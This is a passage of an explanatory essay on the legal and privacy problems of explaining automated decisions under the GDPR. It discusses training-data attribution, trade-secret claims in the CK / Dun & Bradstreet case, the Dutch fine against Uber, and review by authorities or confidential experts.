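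Explanations that cite training examples carry a more direct risk because they disclose the records themselves. Someone who already knew a few facts about C could apply with C's details and see whether C's record was returned as the explanation. Merely learning that a person is in a hospital's or a debt collector's training data can reveal something private.

People with unusual records are probably the most exposed, because such records tend to be influential and would often appear in letters explaining decisions about other people. The parents of the misjudged child in Koh and Liang's altered hospital data would have good reason to want to know that the prediction depended on four patients, but those patients' families would lose the most privacy if the hospital described them.

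The hospital could tell the parents that the prediction depended heavily on four earlier patients, all children, without giving further details. For a decision that depends on 200 records, a lender could describe the group by its average years and repayments. That reveals little about any individual, but it is also much closer to describing the whole dataset.

People who stand to gain from the attribution scores, such as data suppliers paid according to their records' influence, may also try to distort them.

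### Secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet defended its silence by claiming a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights and a lender's training data can both meet that definition. Austrian law went further in the companies' favour by denying people access to their data, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret.

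The Court of Justice held that a country can't settle the matter in advance like this. If a company thinks the information it owes someone contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. Disclosure may be partial, but under the GDPR's preamble the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information".

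CK's case involved both kinds of protected information. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. So that she could check this information, he also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list could have revealed whether the company had misdescribed the formula, but it would have consisted of other people's scores.

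The Dutch draft would hold companies to a similar standard. Hogan Lovells notes that a company could not limit its explanation because of a general worry about trade secrets or people gaming the system. It would have to specify the risk, tell the person that it had limited the explanation, and say why. It might, for example, explain what the algorithm does without disclosing the algorithm itself.

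If the invented lender's applicant asked for C's record, it would first have to count as part of the "logic involved", because the Court's procedure applies to information that the lender owes her on that basis. If the record isn't part of that logic, the authority has nothing to weigh.

### Showing the records to someone else

Disclosing the lender's records to an intermediary reduces most of these difficulties. European data protection authorities can already demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. An authority could compare C's entry with the original file, retrain the model without C or with other seeds, and check whether the label matches what the lender tells the public. An auditor or a court-appointed expert could do the same if the lender had to cooperate.

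An intermediary can also see things that no single applicant could. The Dutch authority's case against Uber began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026), the authority concluded that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had used software alone to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and had told drivers too little about these decisions. It fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber has changed its practices and appealed.

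The person affected gets limited benefit from this. The fine came at least four years after the deactivations, and a driver can't learn from it whether the software was right about him. CK waited even longer. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the law by not explaining itself properly, and that ruling became final. The City Council of Vienna then refused to enforce it, saying the company had already done enough. In February 2025 she was still in court trying to get her explanation.

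An applicant whose case goes to an authority may receive only its conclusion. That could be enough if, for instance, the authority finds that a clerk mistyped C's repayment and the lender has to score the applicant again. If the authority finds no fault, she has to trust that it looked in the right places, because she hasn't seen the records and can't point out what it missed. C has a right under the GDPR to see and correct the entry, but has no particular reason to suspect that it is wrong unless somebody asks.

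The applicant would learn more under an arrangement used in EU trade-secret litigation, where a court can restrict secret documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The Court of Justice did not require this for requests like CK's. A court that adopted a similar arrangement could let the applicant's adviser examine the training records under a duty of confidence and question the lender about them, while C's name stayed out of the letter.
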